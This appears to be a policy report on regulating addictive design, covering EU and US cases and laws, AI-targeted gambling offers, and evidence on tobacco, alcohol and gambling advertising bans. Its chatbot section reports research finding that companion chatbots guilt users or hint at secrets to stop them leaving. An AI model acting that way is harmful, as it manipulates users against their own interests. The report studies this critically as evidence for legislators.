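| Technique | In gambling | Elsewhere | What an inspector could check |
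|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards | Slot machine payouts | Random prizes in a game | Whether chance decides the size or timing of a reward |
| Endless supply | The next spin starts by itself | Autoplay, a feed with no last page | Whether the next item appears without a request |
| Streaks | A free bet for five days' betting in a row | A language app's daily count | Whether missing a day costs the user something |
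| Unprompted messages | An alert that a match is starting | A shopping app's late-night alert | How many messages arrive, and when |
| Personalised selection | Suggested bets | A social media feed | Whether users with different histories see different things |
| Offers timed to weak moments | A free bet just after a heavy loss | A discount for someone who overspends at night | The company's data and models |
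| Simulated attachment | A chatbot host who misses the player | A companion that objects when the user leaves | What it replies to "goodbye" |

Unpredictable rewards are the addictive design feature that scientists have studied longest. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals rewarded after an unpredictable number of responses responded quickly and kept going long after the rewards stopped. A ban on chance rewards is easy to write, but it would also cover raffles and packs of football stickers, so legislators would have to limit it, perhaps to rewards for spending more time or money on a service.

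Autoplay and endless feeds are easier to check, because anyone with a phone can see whether the next item starts by itself. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Schaffner, Chetty and colleagues (2025) found that people watched less per day and in shorter sessions with autoplay off. The study was small and measured viewing time rather than harm.

Offers timed to weak moments are the hardest to regulate, and they are what people fear most from system A. The software may have learned only that messages at 11 p.m. bring in more deposits, with no record of why. Legislators could use a cruder rule that anyone can check, such as a ban on promotions at night or within a day of a heavy loss. It would miss some weak moments and block some harmless offers.

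### Cases under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to users' mental wellbeing. Its articles don't mention addictive design, so the Commission has to argue that a design creates such a risk.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission thinks endless scrolling can put users into "autopilot mode". A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported 2025 sales target of $186 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

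NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that in July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook, whose owner, Meta, could face a fine in the billions of euros. In November the Commission returned to TikTok, this time over "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows a user more and more of one kind of harmful content. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites research by Dittmer's organisation, Amnesty International, in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in under an hour.

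The companies can still contest all these findings. The Commission opened the two cases on addictive design in February and May 2024, and each took about two years to get even this far. Dittmer blames the structure of the Act, which relies on platforms' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove that a company has not done enough. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

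The Commission can move faster when the feature is narrow. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the reward scheme. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and by August the Commission had made the withdrawal binding. A points scheme is much easier to identify and remove than a feed, which is the whole product.

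### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025) called for a law on "persuasive technologies" such as targeted advertising, addictive design and in-app currencies. The Commission has since proposed two laws, the KIDS Act for children and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers generally. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

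The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would cover offline businesses too and would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Treating continued use this way matters for free apps, whose users spend time rather than money. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

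The proposal would ban ten deceptive tricks, such as fake notifications, for everyone. But for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions, Article 17 mainly requires an off switch for adults. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She expects the switches, like cookie banners, to annoy everyone and protect few people.

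Her worry seems justified, because the people who most need the switch are probably the least likely to look for it at one in the morning. But a company could keep asking users to turn autoplay back on, so an off-by-default rule would also need the proposal's ban on nagging people to reverse their decisions.

According to the Chinese newspaper report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), the Commission estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time, while compliance would cost €678 million a year. The harm estimate depends heavily on how much of people's screen time the Commission counts as lost. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and companies would have a year to comply after the law came into force.

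### American feed laws and the 2026 trial

New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars social media platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to under-18s without a parent's consent, or sending them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The Act defines an addictive feed by how it works, as one that uses information about the viewer or the viewer's device to select or rank material that users have shared, so nobody has to show that anyone is addicted. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after she finalises them.

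California passed a similar law, SB 976, in the same year. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that it violates free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the restrictions on feeds as a whole. The judges reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how it works, so companies would have to bring their own cases. The court did block a requirement to hide "like" counts from children by default, because it singled out one kind of content. In 2024 the Supreme Court had protected platforms' editorial choices but had not ruled on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. From January 2027, the law also requires platforms to take reasonable steps to work out which users are children.

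Both laws regulate practices, but only within one industry. They cover platforms where users share content, so they don't apply to slot games or Netflix's autoplay.

Lawsuits have gone further in challenging product design. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. argued that Meta's platforms and Google's YouTube had hooked her as a child. She had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media, and her lawyers produced a 2015 Meta document that discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them. 张 reports that in March 2026 the court held both companies liable and awarded $6 million. Four states, including California and Colorado, demanded $1.4 trillion from Meta over similar allegations.

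Because her lawyers sued over the design, they could avoid a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The award is tiny for companies of that size, and one person's case cannot show how many others the design has harmed. But many other plaintiffs have made the same claim, so the companies have reason to reconsider their designs before any legislature requires it.

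### Chatbots as addictive products

An AI product can itself be hard to stop using. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a Claims Journal article by a researcher in the field, argues that generative AI has addictive properties. It acknowledges that the science is unsettled and that some scientists prefer the term "problematic use".

In the largest early trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or talked and whether the subject was personal. These variations had only modest effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but they chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show how using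 it compares with not using it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively, but this too is a correlation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to establishing cause and effect by varying how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user in randomised trials with 3,532 people. A month of conversations did not improve people's emotional health, and there were some signs that attachment grew while enjoyment faded. That combination is typical of addiction, though a month is too short to show a disorder.

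The most useful study for legislators, De Freitas and colleagues (2025), examines a single technique, trying to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. Chatbots on six popular companion apps did this in about two-fifths of the 1,200 goodbyes studied, for instance by making users feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics raised the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, since people normally send very few messages after a goodbye. But people kept talking out of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment, which is a reasonable sign that the tactics work against users' interests.

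California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If the operator knows that the user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is more. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that clause. The law protects people in a crisis but still allows chatbots to manipulate users who try to say goodbye. New York's law on companion chatbots, which took effect two months earlier, similarly requires crisis procedures and regular reminders.

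If legislators ranked industries by harm, companion apps would be hard to place. They are software, but they resemble entertainment, and their users may treat them as therapy. If "AI companies" were the harmful industry, a firm that makes medical software would face the same rules as one that makes artificial girlfriends. If the category were only companion apps, the rules would not cover ChatGPT, the product in which Fang and colleagues measured dependence. California's legislators instead defined a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. They still had to exclude customer-service bots and game characters who talk only about the game. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their revenue comes from dependent users, so any estimate of the industry's harm would be largely guesswork.

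### Objections to the approach

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover "a whole swath of engaging media, from books to television". The criticism of the wording is fair, because companies would not know in advance what was legal if a court had to decide whether each feature caused compulsive use.

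Legislators can avoid that by naming features, as New York did with feeds. An inspector needs no theory of addiction to check whether a video starts by itself. The science still matters for choosing which features to name, and it is uneven. The World Health Organization recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no equivalent for social media or chatbots. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), from the Commission's own scientists, also discusses gaps in the evidence. Weak evidence may be enough to justify a measure as mild as an off switch, but it would not justify banning personalised feeds for adults, many of whom like them.

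ITIF also says that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. The two do differ, since someone can spend a long evening reading a good novel without being addicted, but economists can measure the difference to some extent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, in which they paid people to cut down and gave them a tool to limit their own screen time. They estimated that 31% of social media use came from problems of self-control, meaning that people would have preferred to avoid it. People apparently wanted the rest. The limit tool reduced use by about 16%, so optional controls do help, at least among people who volunteer for such a study.

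Apple, Google and TikTok made a different objection in the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act. They argued that existing law already covers these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, at least for deceptive design, but points out that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The two-year investigations of TikTok and Meta support her point. Lists of banned features would shorten the argument, but companies would then invent features not on the lists. The proposal should help by letting the Commission add deceptive practices without a new law.

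### System A at the betting company and the supermarket

Article 17 doesn't list bonuses among its features, so whether system A is prohibited would depend mostly on the proposal's general ban on unfair practices. That ban doesn't mention AI and would apply equally to a clerk using a spreadsheet. Its test of vulnerability also fits compulsive gamblers better than the one in Article 5 of the AI Act, because it includes circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal thinks even this is too narrow, since tiredness or loneliness can change how people respond to pressure.

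In the worked example, A sends £5 offers to 50 heavy losers. If the Finnish survey is a guide, about 15 of them have a gambling problem. Removing those 15 would cost the company £2,925 of the £9,750 that the campaign earns. The company also runs C, the harm-detection system, so a regulator could compare C's flags with A's mailing list. Any name on both lists is good evidence that the company knew it was tempting someone who showed signs of harm. If C's threshold is so high that it flags nobody, the lists will not overlap and the regulator will have little evidence.

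The supermarket uses the same formula. Suppose a £2 wine voucher raises any shopper's chance of buying wine this month by 10 percentage points. The voucher earns 0.10 × £60 − £2 = £4 if the shopper's wine brings in £60 of profit, and loses £1.50 if it brings in £5. The software therefore sends vouchers only to the heaviest buyers. Some of them may be dependent on alcohol, while others buy for a large family or a book club. The supermarket has no system C and no duty to build one. The proposal's articles on personalised adverts and prices state that traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable.

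So one rule would apply to both companies but would catch the bookmaker far more often, because gambling regulators require bookmakers to look for harm. The rule is fairly unlikely to catch a supermarket that chooses not to look.

A ban on using sensitive data would not close the gap. Article 12 would forbid adverts based on profiling with health data, a term the EU's Court of Justice has read broadly enough to include online orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy. A score for "probable gambling addict" would probably count as health data, but advertisers could probably still use a score for "expected loss", which selects many of the same people. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerability, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits it.

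Legislators could instead require every company that personalises offers to let customers block promotions for a type of product. A shopper who is trying to stop drinking could turn off wine vouchers, and a gambler could turn off free bets, without having to prove a diagnosis. Like Ohio's proposal for people who use responsible-gambling tools, this would miss anyone who doesn't sign up.

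## Why tobacco, alcohol and gambling marketing was restricted, and what the restrictions achieved

Opt-outs and bans on single techniques leave companies free to reach the same people in other ways. Governments have faced that problem in ordinary advertising since the 1960s, first with cigarettes and later with alcohol and gambling.

### Tobacco

In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Three years later the Federal Communications Commission told broadcasters that carried cigarette adverts to air health warnings too, and Americans soon saw about one warning for every three adverts. Congress then banned cigarette adverts on television and radio from January 1971. Legislators cited health, and worried especially about children, who could hardly avoid adverts between programmes. Addiction was not yet central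 to the argument. The 1964 report had called smoking a habit, and Surgeon General's reports did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988.

The tobacco companies had offered to leave television before Congress made them. One attraction was that the warnings would disappear too, since stations had to air them only to balance cigarette adverts. A 1998 settlement with the states barred the companies from using billboards and cartoon characters because these appealed to children. A 2009 law banned words such as "light" and "mild" on packets because they misled smokers about the danger.

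The EU banned tobacco adverts on television in 1989 and nearly all other tobacco advertising in 1998. Its powers over public health are limited, so legislators justified the 1998 directive as a way to remove differences between national laws that hampered trade. The Court of Justice annulled that directive in 2000. A narrower directive of 2003 covers the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship, and leaves rules on poster and cinema advertising to each country.

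The WHO's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005, is the strictest of these measures. It requires governments to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, as far as their constitutions allow. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The convention defines advertising by its aim or likely effect, so a discount offer texted to a smoker counts as advertising, just as a poster does.

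### Alcohol

France's Loi Évin of 1991 covers both tobacco and alcohol. It bans alcohol adverts on television and in cinemas and stops drinks companies from sponsoring sport. In other media, adverts may give facts such as the drink's strength, origin and ingredients, and must carry a health warning. Supporters justified the law as a way to protect public health and young people.

The law lists the media where alcohol advertising is legal and forbids it in all others. Legislators allowed billboards throughout the country in 1994. Online alcohol advertising was illegal by default until 2009, when they added most of the internet to the list. In 2016 they exempted material about wine regions and their heritage.

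Most other rich countries rely more on the industry to restrain itself. American distillers voluntarily agreed to keep spirits adverts off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, until one of them broke the agreement in 1996. Britain also relies on industry codes.

### Gambling

Before the Gambling Act 2005, only bingo, football pools and lotteries could advertise on British television and radio. According to UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026), the principle was that the state should tolerate gambling but not encourage it. Bookmakers could serve people who already wanted to bet but could not try to attract new customers. The Act dropped that principle, and the industry now spends over £1 billion a year on advertising.

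Several European countries also opened their gambling markets and later restricted advertising. Italy licensed online betting in the 2000s and banned almost all gambling advertising in 2018. The ban was part of a "dignity decree" promoted by Luigi Di Maio, then leader of the Five Star Movement, who presented the ban as a measure against gambling addiction. Belgium banned most gambling adverts from July 2023, including personal messages by email and text, and gave sports clubs until 2028 to find other sponsors.

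The Netherlands legalised online gambling in October 2021, and a surge in advertising followed. Within nine months the government had banned celebrities from gambling adverts, and in July 2023 it banned "untargeted" advertising on television, on radio and in public places. Companies could still advertise online if they could show that at least 95% of the people they reached were 24 or older. James Grimes, a campaigner who has recovered from a gambling addiction, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee in June 2026 that he thought the Dutch government had just proposed a full ban (*Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026).

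| Industry and place | Main marketing rule | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, under the WHO convention | Near-total ban | Disease and death |
| Tobacco, United States | Bans on broadcast adverts and billboards, limits on wording | Health, children, deception |
| Alcohol, France | Bans on some media, facts only in the rest | Health, young people |
| Alcohol, Britain | Industry codes | Children, heavy drinking |
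| Gambling, Italy and Belgium | Near-total ban, with exceptions for lotteries | Addiction |
| Gambling, Netherlands | Ban on untargeted adverts and sponsorship | Young people, addiction |
| Gambling, Britain | Licence conditions and industry codes | Children, vulnerable people |

### Why the rules do not follow the harm

These rules range from near-total bans through partial limits to licence conditions and voluntary codes. Tobacco faces the strictest rules in most countries and also kills the most people, more than 7 million a year worldwide by the WHO's count. Alcohol kills about 2.6 million, and nobody has a comparable figure for gambling. Yet Italy and Belgium ban most gambling adverts while letting brewers advertise on television, which suggests that harm alone doesn't determine how strict the rules are.

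Politics explains much of the difference. Wine is a large French industry with supporters in every party, and each relaxation of the Loi Évin helped it. Lotteries raise money for governments and good causes, so governments usually exempt them. A British peer, Lord Smith of Hindhead, told the minister for gambling that someone who spends £1,000 a year on the National Lottery is a "hero", while someone who spends it with an online bookmaker is "almost a social degenerate" in many people's eyes. The lottery exemption is easier to defend than he allowed, because problem gamblers supply a much smaller share of lottery revenue than of sports betting revenue in the Connecticut estimates. But governments exempted lotteries long before anyone made such estimates.

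The Dutch restrictions came quickly partly because the adverts appeared quickly and voters noticed them. Alcohol advertising had been familiar for generations, and governments sometimes relaxed the rules on it. *Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol Advertising Bans* (Saffer, 2000) lists Canada, Denmark, New Zealand and Finland among the countries that had recently rescinded bans.

Whether a product is addictive does not settle whether its marketing should be restricted. WHO's *Restricting digital marketing in the context of tobacco, alcohol, food and beverages* (2023) covers unhealthy food and breast-milk substitutes as well as tobacco and alcohol, but not gambling. Infant formula is not addictive, but the WHO recommends banning its marketing because it wants mothers to breastfeed. So a legislator who wants AI rules to vary by industry cannot copy existing marketing restrictions and assume that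 they rank industries by measured harm.

### Adult choice and addiction

Vaughan Lewis, a keen gambler and a consultant to the Betting and Gaming Council, the gambling industry's trade body, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that most people who bet enjoy it and come to no harm, and that blanket restrictions treat all of them as victims. He warned that if the state stops trusting people to make their own decisions about betting, it may restrict other products next. Economists sometimes add that advertising tells customers about better prices, so a ban can protect big established brands from newcomers.

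John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic case against paternalism, but Mill was less sure that his argument protected promoters. He thought the state must tolerate gambling, but found it hard to decide whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house. He saw considerable force in the argument that people should choose for themselves, as "free as possible from the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations" for profit. Advertising limits fit this distinction between using a product and promoting it fairly well, since they leave the product on sale.

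The argument that marketing undermines addicted people who have already chosen to stop is strongest for tobacco, because most adult smokers started as teenagers and most say they want to quit. Even Dan Waugh, a consultant who appeared with Lewis, accepted that gambling adverts can be a problem for people trying to cut down. He did not think this justified a ban, and suggested technology that would let them block the adverts.

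The reply is weaker where few customers are addicted. Smokers with nicotine use disorder smoke about nine in ten American cigarettes, so a ban on cigarette adverts deprives few people of anything they value. But most people who see a betting advert have no gambling problem. The case for restricting betting adverts is partly strengthened by the harm gambling does to others. A Gambling Commission survey described to the committee found that 5.3% of British adults with a gambler close to them had suffered a severe consequence, most often the breakdown of a relationship.

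### How a partial ban can fail

Companies advertise until the next advert barely pays for itself, so the last adverts they buy have little effect. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, a summary of Henry Saffer's research, uses this to explain why studies disagree. National cigarette advertising budgets are so large that changes in them hardly affect smoking. Studies are more likely to find an effect when they compare local areas, where budgets are smaller, or examine bans that remove nearly all advertising.

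Suppose a company's first £10 million of advertising each year recruits 100,000 smokers, the next £10 million recruits 20,000 more, and further spending recruits nobody. The company spends £20 million and gains 120,000 smokers. If the government bans television adverts, the company can move that money to magazines and still gain 120,000. If the ban instead forces it to halve its budget, it gains 100,000, only one-sixth fewer. But if the government closes so many channels that the company can spend only £2 million, it gains 20,000, five-sixths fewer.

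The effects of the American broadcast ban of 1971 roughly fit this model. Cigarette companies cut their marketing spending by about 30% that year, but by 1975 they were spending more than before the ban, without adjusting for inflation. Smoking fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to just under 4,000 in 1970, while the warnings were on the air, then rose to about 4,150 in 1973. Other things changed in those years, but the ban did not produce the drop its supporters wanted, and losing the warnings may have done harm.

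### The tobacco studies

The best-known test of whether advertising bans reduce smoking is Saffer and Chaloupka's *Tobacco Advertising* (1999, published in a journal in 2000). They used data from 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992, and counted how many of seven kinds of advertising each country banned each year. They classed five or more bans as comprehensive and three or four as limited. After allowing for factors such as prices and incomes, they estimated that comprehensive bans cut cigarette consumption by 6.3%, while limited bans had little or no effect. They expected the billboard ban in the 1998 American settlement to have little effect. They seem to have been right at least about spending, since companies' marketing budgets roughly doubled over the next five years, to about $15 billion, most of it spent on price discounts.

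The Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health, an American government body, gave the same explanation in 2000, that companies move their advertising money from banned media to the rest. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes a comparison of 102 countries in which tobacco consumption per person fell by about 8% where bans were complete and by 1% where they were incomplete. That comparison is cruder, because countries that ban all tobacco adverts also tend to tax cigarettes and restrict smoking.

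Later work has softened the claim that partial bans are useless. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption*, added 30 developing countries and covered 1990 to 2005. According to *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* (2019), he found that limited bans reduced smoking too. In the developing countries alone, he estimated reductions of about 24% from comprehensive bans and 14% from limited ones. These effects are suspiciously large for advertising rules alone, but partial bans may well do more where companies have fewer other channels to move to.

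Other studies found weaker evidence that advertising bans reduce smoking. Of four early comparisons between developed countries, two found modest effects from comprehensive bans and two found none. The *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* (2015) covered four reviews of advertising bans, none of which found clear reductions in smoking. Akter et al. (2023), in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions*, compared many tobacco policies and concluded that campaigns, smoking bans, health warnings and taxes were probably the most effective; advertising bans were not among them.

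The most recent pooled estimate, *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans* (2025), combines 16 studies:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a ban | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being a smoker | Odds 20% lower | 5% to 32% lower |
| Starting to smoke | Risk 37% lower | 18% to 52% lower |
| Quitting | Odds 10% higher | 14% lower to 40% higher |

In a country where a quarter of adults smoke, 20% lower odds of smoking would mean that about 21% smoke. The researchers think comprehensive bans probably do more than this average, according to BMJ Group (2025), which published the review. The average is uncertain, though, because the studies' results differed far more than chance would explain. None randomly assigned countries to a ban, and countries where the public is already turning against smoking are more likely to adopt one.

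The pooled studies suggest that tobacco advertising bans keep people from starting to smoke, but there is no clear sign that they help existing smokers quit. The result on quitting matters more for gambling, because System A chooses which existing account holders get a bonus. The tobacco studies are therefore better evidence for restricting adverts that recruit new gamblers than for restricting offers to existing ones. The Australian experiment with direct messages is a closer match for those offers.

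### The alcohol studies

The Cochrane review of alcohol advertising bans by Siegfried and colleagues (2014) was limited to studies with strong designs and included four. One was a laboratory trial in the Netherlands, in which 80 young men watched a film with an advert break and could help themselves to drinks. Those who saw neutral adverts drank about 0.7 fewer alcoholic drinks than those who saw alcohol adverts. This shows that adverts can prompt someone to drink within the next hour, but the trial did not measure drinking over a year.

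The other three studies followed sales in Canadian provinces before and after a change in the law. In two provinces that banned adverts, beer consumption was about 1% higher than expected, with a margin of error from 5% lower to 7% higher. In a province that lifted its ban, total alcohol sales did not rise. The reviewers rated the evidence as very weak and drew no conclusion. Canadians could still see adverts in American magazines and on American television, so the bans were partial in practice.

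Saffer estimated in 2000 that one additional advertising ban could cut drinking by 5% to 8%. He also found that falling consumption makes governments less likely to pass new bans or keep old ones. If heavy-drinking countries are the ones that adopt bans, a simple comparison between countries will make bans look less effective than they are. He tried to correct for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Nelson and Young (2001) also compared rich countries and found no reduction in drinking from broadcast bans.

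Clearer evidence comes from Norway, which banned nearly all alcohol advertising in 1975. Rossow (2021) estimated that the ban reduced recorded sales by about 7%, close to the estimate for comprehensive tobacco advertising bans. But this evidence covers only one country, and recorded sales exclude home-made spirits, which Norwegians produced in large quantities.

The effect of France's Loi Évin is harder to assess. The French drank about 26 litres of pure alcohol per adult in 1961 and about 12 by the late 2010s, but the decline began three decades before the law, mostly because people stopped drinking cheap wine with every meal. An official evaluation in the late 1990s found little sign that the law had changed consumption. Gallopel-Morvan and colleagues (2017) surveyed French teenagers and found that many still saw alcohol adverts in supermarkets, in films, on posters and online. They concluded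 that the law, as relaxed by successive governments, did not protect young people from exposure to alcohol advertising. The law may still have prevented a worse outcome, since nobody knows how much the industry would have spent on advertising through French television and football without it.

### The gambling studies

Good evidence links gambling adverts to more gambling. In the study that Grimes described to the committee, men bet 16% to 24% more often on 2022 football World Cup matches shown on ITV, which carried gambling adverts, than on those shown on the BBC, which had none. Viewers' habits did not determine which channel showed a match, so this is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, although the matches may have differed in appeal.

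There is much less evidence about what restrictions do. In Italy, stakes rose from roughly €107 billion in 2018 to more than €150 billion in 2024 despite the ban. Stakes include winnings that people bet again, and players' losses rose much more slowly, but no sharp fall followed the ban. Companies have also found ways around Italy's broad rule. Lewis told the committee that gambling companies still sponsor three teams in Serie A, the top football league. Some do it through sports-news brands that share a bookmaker's name.

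British voluntary limits have the same problem on a larger scale. Since 2019 bookmakers have kept their commercials off television from five minutes before until five minutes after live matches that start before 9 p.m. Grainne Hurst, who runs the Betting and Gaming Council, said this had cut children's exposure to the adverts during those periods by 97%. Raffaello Rossi, a marketing researcher at the University of Bristol, told the same committee that his team had counted 13,000 gambling messages during such periods, on shirts, pitchside boards and elsewhere in the stadium. The agreement covers only commercials, so both figures can be right.

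Rossi's team also counted gambling messages in broadcasts and on social media during the Premier League's opening weekend, and found about 11,000 in 2023, 29,000 in 2024 and 27,000 in 2025. A code of conduct meant to limit exposure came into force between the first two counts. Three weekends are too few to show that the code made things worse, but they are fairly strong evidence that it did not reduce the total. Rossi expected the league's ban on front-of-shirt sponsors, due in 2026, to remove only about 9% of the messages. Waugh replied that 9% is still a meaningful cut, and noted that children's weekly gambling fell by about two-thirds between 2011 and 2024 while shirt sponsorship grew. His comparison is a reason not to attribute all gambling by children to advertising, though children mostly gamble in ways that bookmakers don't advertise, such as arcade machines and bets with friends.

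The gambling industry also repeats its warning that customers will move to illegal sites. Will Prochaska, who leads the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said those sites make up about 9% of the British online market. He cited research by Virve Marionneau and Heather Wardle that found more than half of people using unlicensed casinos did so to get around their own self-exclusion. Advertising by licensed companies is unlikely to keep those customers, because licensed companies have to turn them away.

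Dutch figures look more worrying. The regulator estimated that about half of the money spent on online gambling in 2025 went to illegal sites, although about nine in ten players used legal ones. But the government had also tightened deposit limits in late 2024 and raised gambling tax in 2025. The gap suggests that heavy spenders moved to illegal sites, which deposit limits would explain better than a ban on television adverts. In Britain, according to Harris Hagan, a House of Commons committee had earlier concluded that the evidence linking advertising to harm looked much stronger than the evidence of displacement to illegal sites. That is a fair judgement on the research so far, but neither body of evidence is strong on the effects of a near-total ban.

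### The British dispute of 2026

The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (17 September 2026) called a comprehensive advertising ban the "most effective policy option" for reducing gambling harm. The committee was following up a 2020 inquiry whose advertising proposals governments had largely ignored. It argued that fewer adverts would mean fewer gamblers and therefore fewer problem gamblers. It accepted that the industry would shrink, and proposed a transition period and an exemption for adverts at horse and greyhound tracks. It also asked the government to assess whether the ban should cover lotteries.

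The industry disputed the committee's estimate that between 1.0 and 1.5 million adults in Britain have a gambling problem. Waugh preferred a health survey that suggests about 350,000. According to *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call* (Bjoerck, 2026), critics also questioned the report's reasoning on illegal sites and its timing, as other reforms were still new. Campaigners have interests as well. The same donor, Derek Webb, supports Prochaska's coalition and pays for help with the parliamentary work of Lord Foster, who led the former committee's side of the inquiry.

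The government had told the committee in June that research did not establish a clear causal link between advertising and harm. Rossi called this standard misleading, because people see gambling adverts everywhere and no researcher can isolate the effect of one. He added that ministers had not demanded such proof before restricting adverts for unhealthy food in January 2026. Bacta, the trade association for amusement arcades, also said causation is hard to establish, but warned that researchers might confuse being aware of an advert with being harmed by it.

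Rossi is right that nobody can run a trial on a whole country's exposure, but he overstates the difficulty for direct marketing. Researchers in Australia have run an experiment on it, and companies that use uplift models often withhold offers from a random group of customers to measure the offers' effect. A regulator with access to those records could compare the two groups' losses, self-exclusions and cancelled withdrawals without recruiting volunteers. The British government plans to fund advertising research with part of its new levy on gambling companies, and requiring companies to hand over the data from these tests would be a good use of that money.

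In November the government rejected the ban, saying it would not target the people most at risk and could make it harder to tell licensed companies from illegal ones (Bjoerck). Longley (2026), in *Where does the UK gambling ad ban campaign go from here?*, adds that ministers feared the effect on sport. He expects campaigners to keep going.

Prochaska had argued the opposite about illegal sites, that after a ban every remaining advert would be illegal and so easier to spot. Social media moderators would find it much easier to remove all gambling adverts than to check each one against a list of licences, which the companies have told ministers they struggle to do now. But customers who had never seen a licensed bookmaker's name would find it harder to recognise a legal site when they searched for somewhere to bet. The government is consulting on a ban on advertising and sponsorship by unlicensed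 operators (House of Lords Library, 2026).

Ministers did accept that their power over online gambling adverts should be widened. The Gambling Act lets the secretary of state make regulations on gambling adverts, but section 333(6) restricts that power online, where much of the advertising now is. The government said it would seek to remove the restriction when it finds a suitable bill. Until Parliament passes one, a minister who decided to restrict gambling adverts could do so more easily offline than online.

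### What carries over to AI targeting

A ban on AI-made offers is a narrow partial ban, because companies could make similar offers with a spreadsheet. A ban on all personalised offers is broader but may still do less than supporters hope. In the worked example, the betting company would earn £2,850 less by sending the £5 offer to all 1,000 customers than by targeting the 50 heavy losers, but the heavy losers would still get it. An offer that raised everyone's chance of depositing by 10 percentage points would bring in £11,900, or £11.90 per customer, so the company would drop any uniform offer that cost more than that. With targeting, it could spend up to £200 on each heavy loser. The ban would therefore end lavish treatment of VIPs but not small free bets.

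The Dutch government banned untargeted gambling adverts but allowed targeted ones. This protected children from television commercials and gave bookmakers a reason to invest in targeting. The policy was sensible if the only worry was age, since companies can use data to avoid teenagers. But they can use the same data to find people who lose heavily. A ban on mass advertising therefore also needs a rule on what data companies may use for the advertising that remains.

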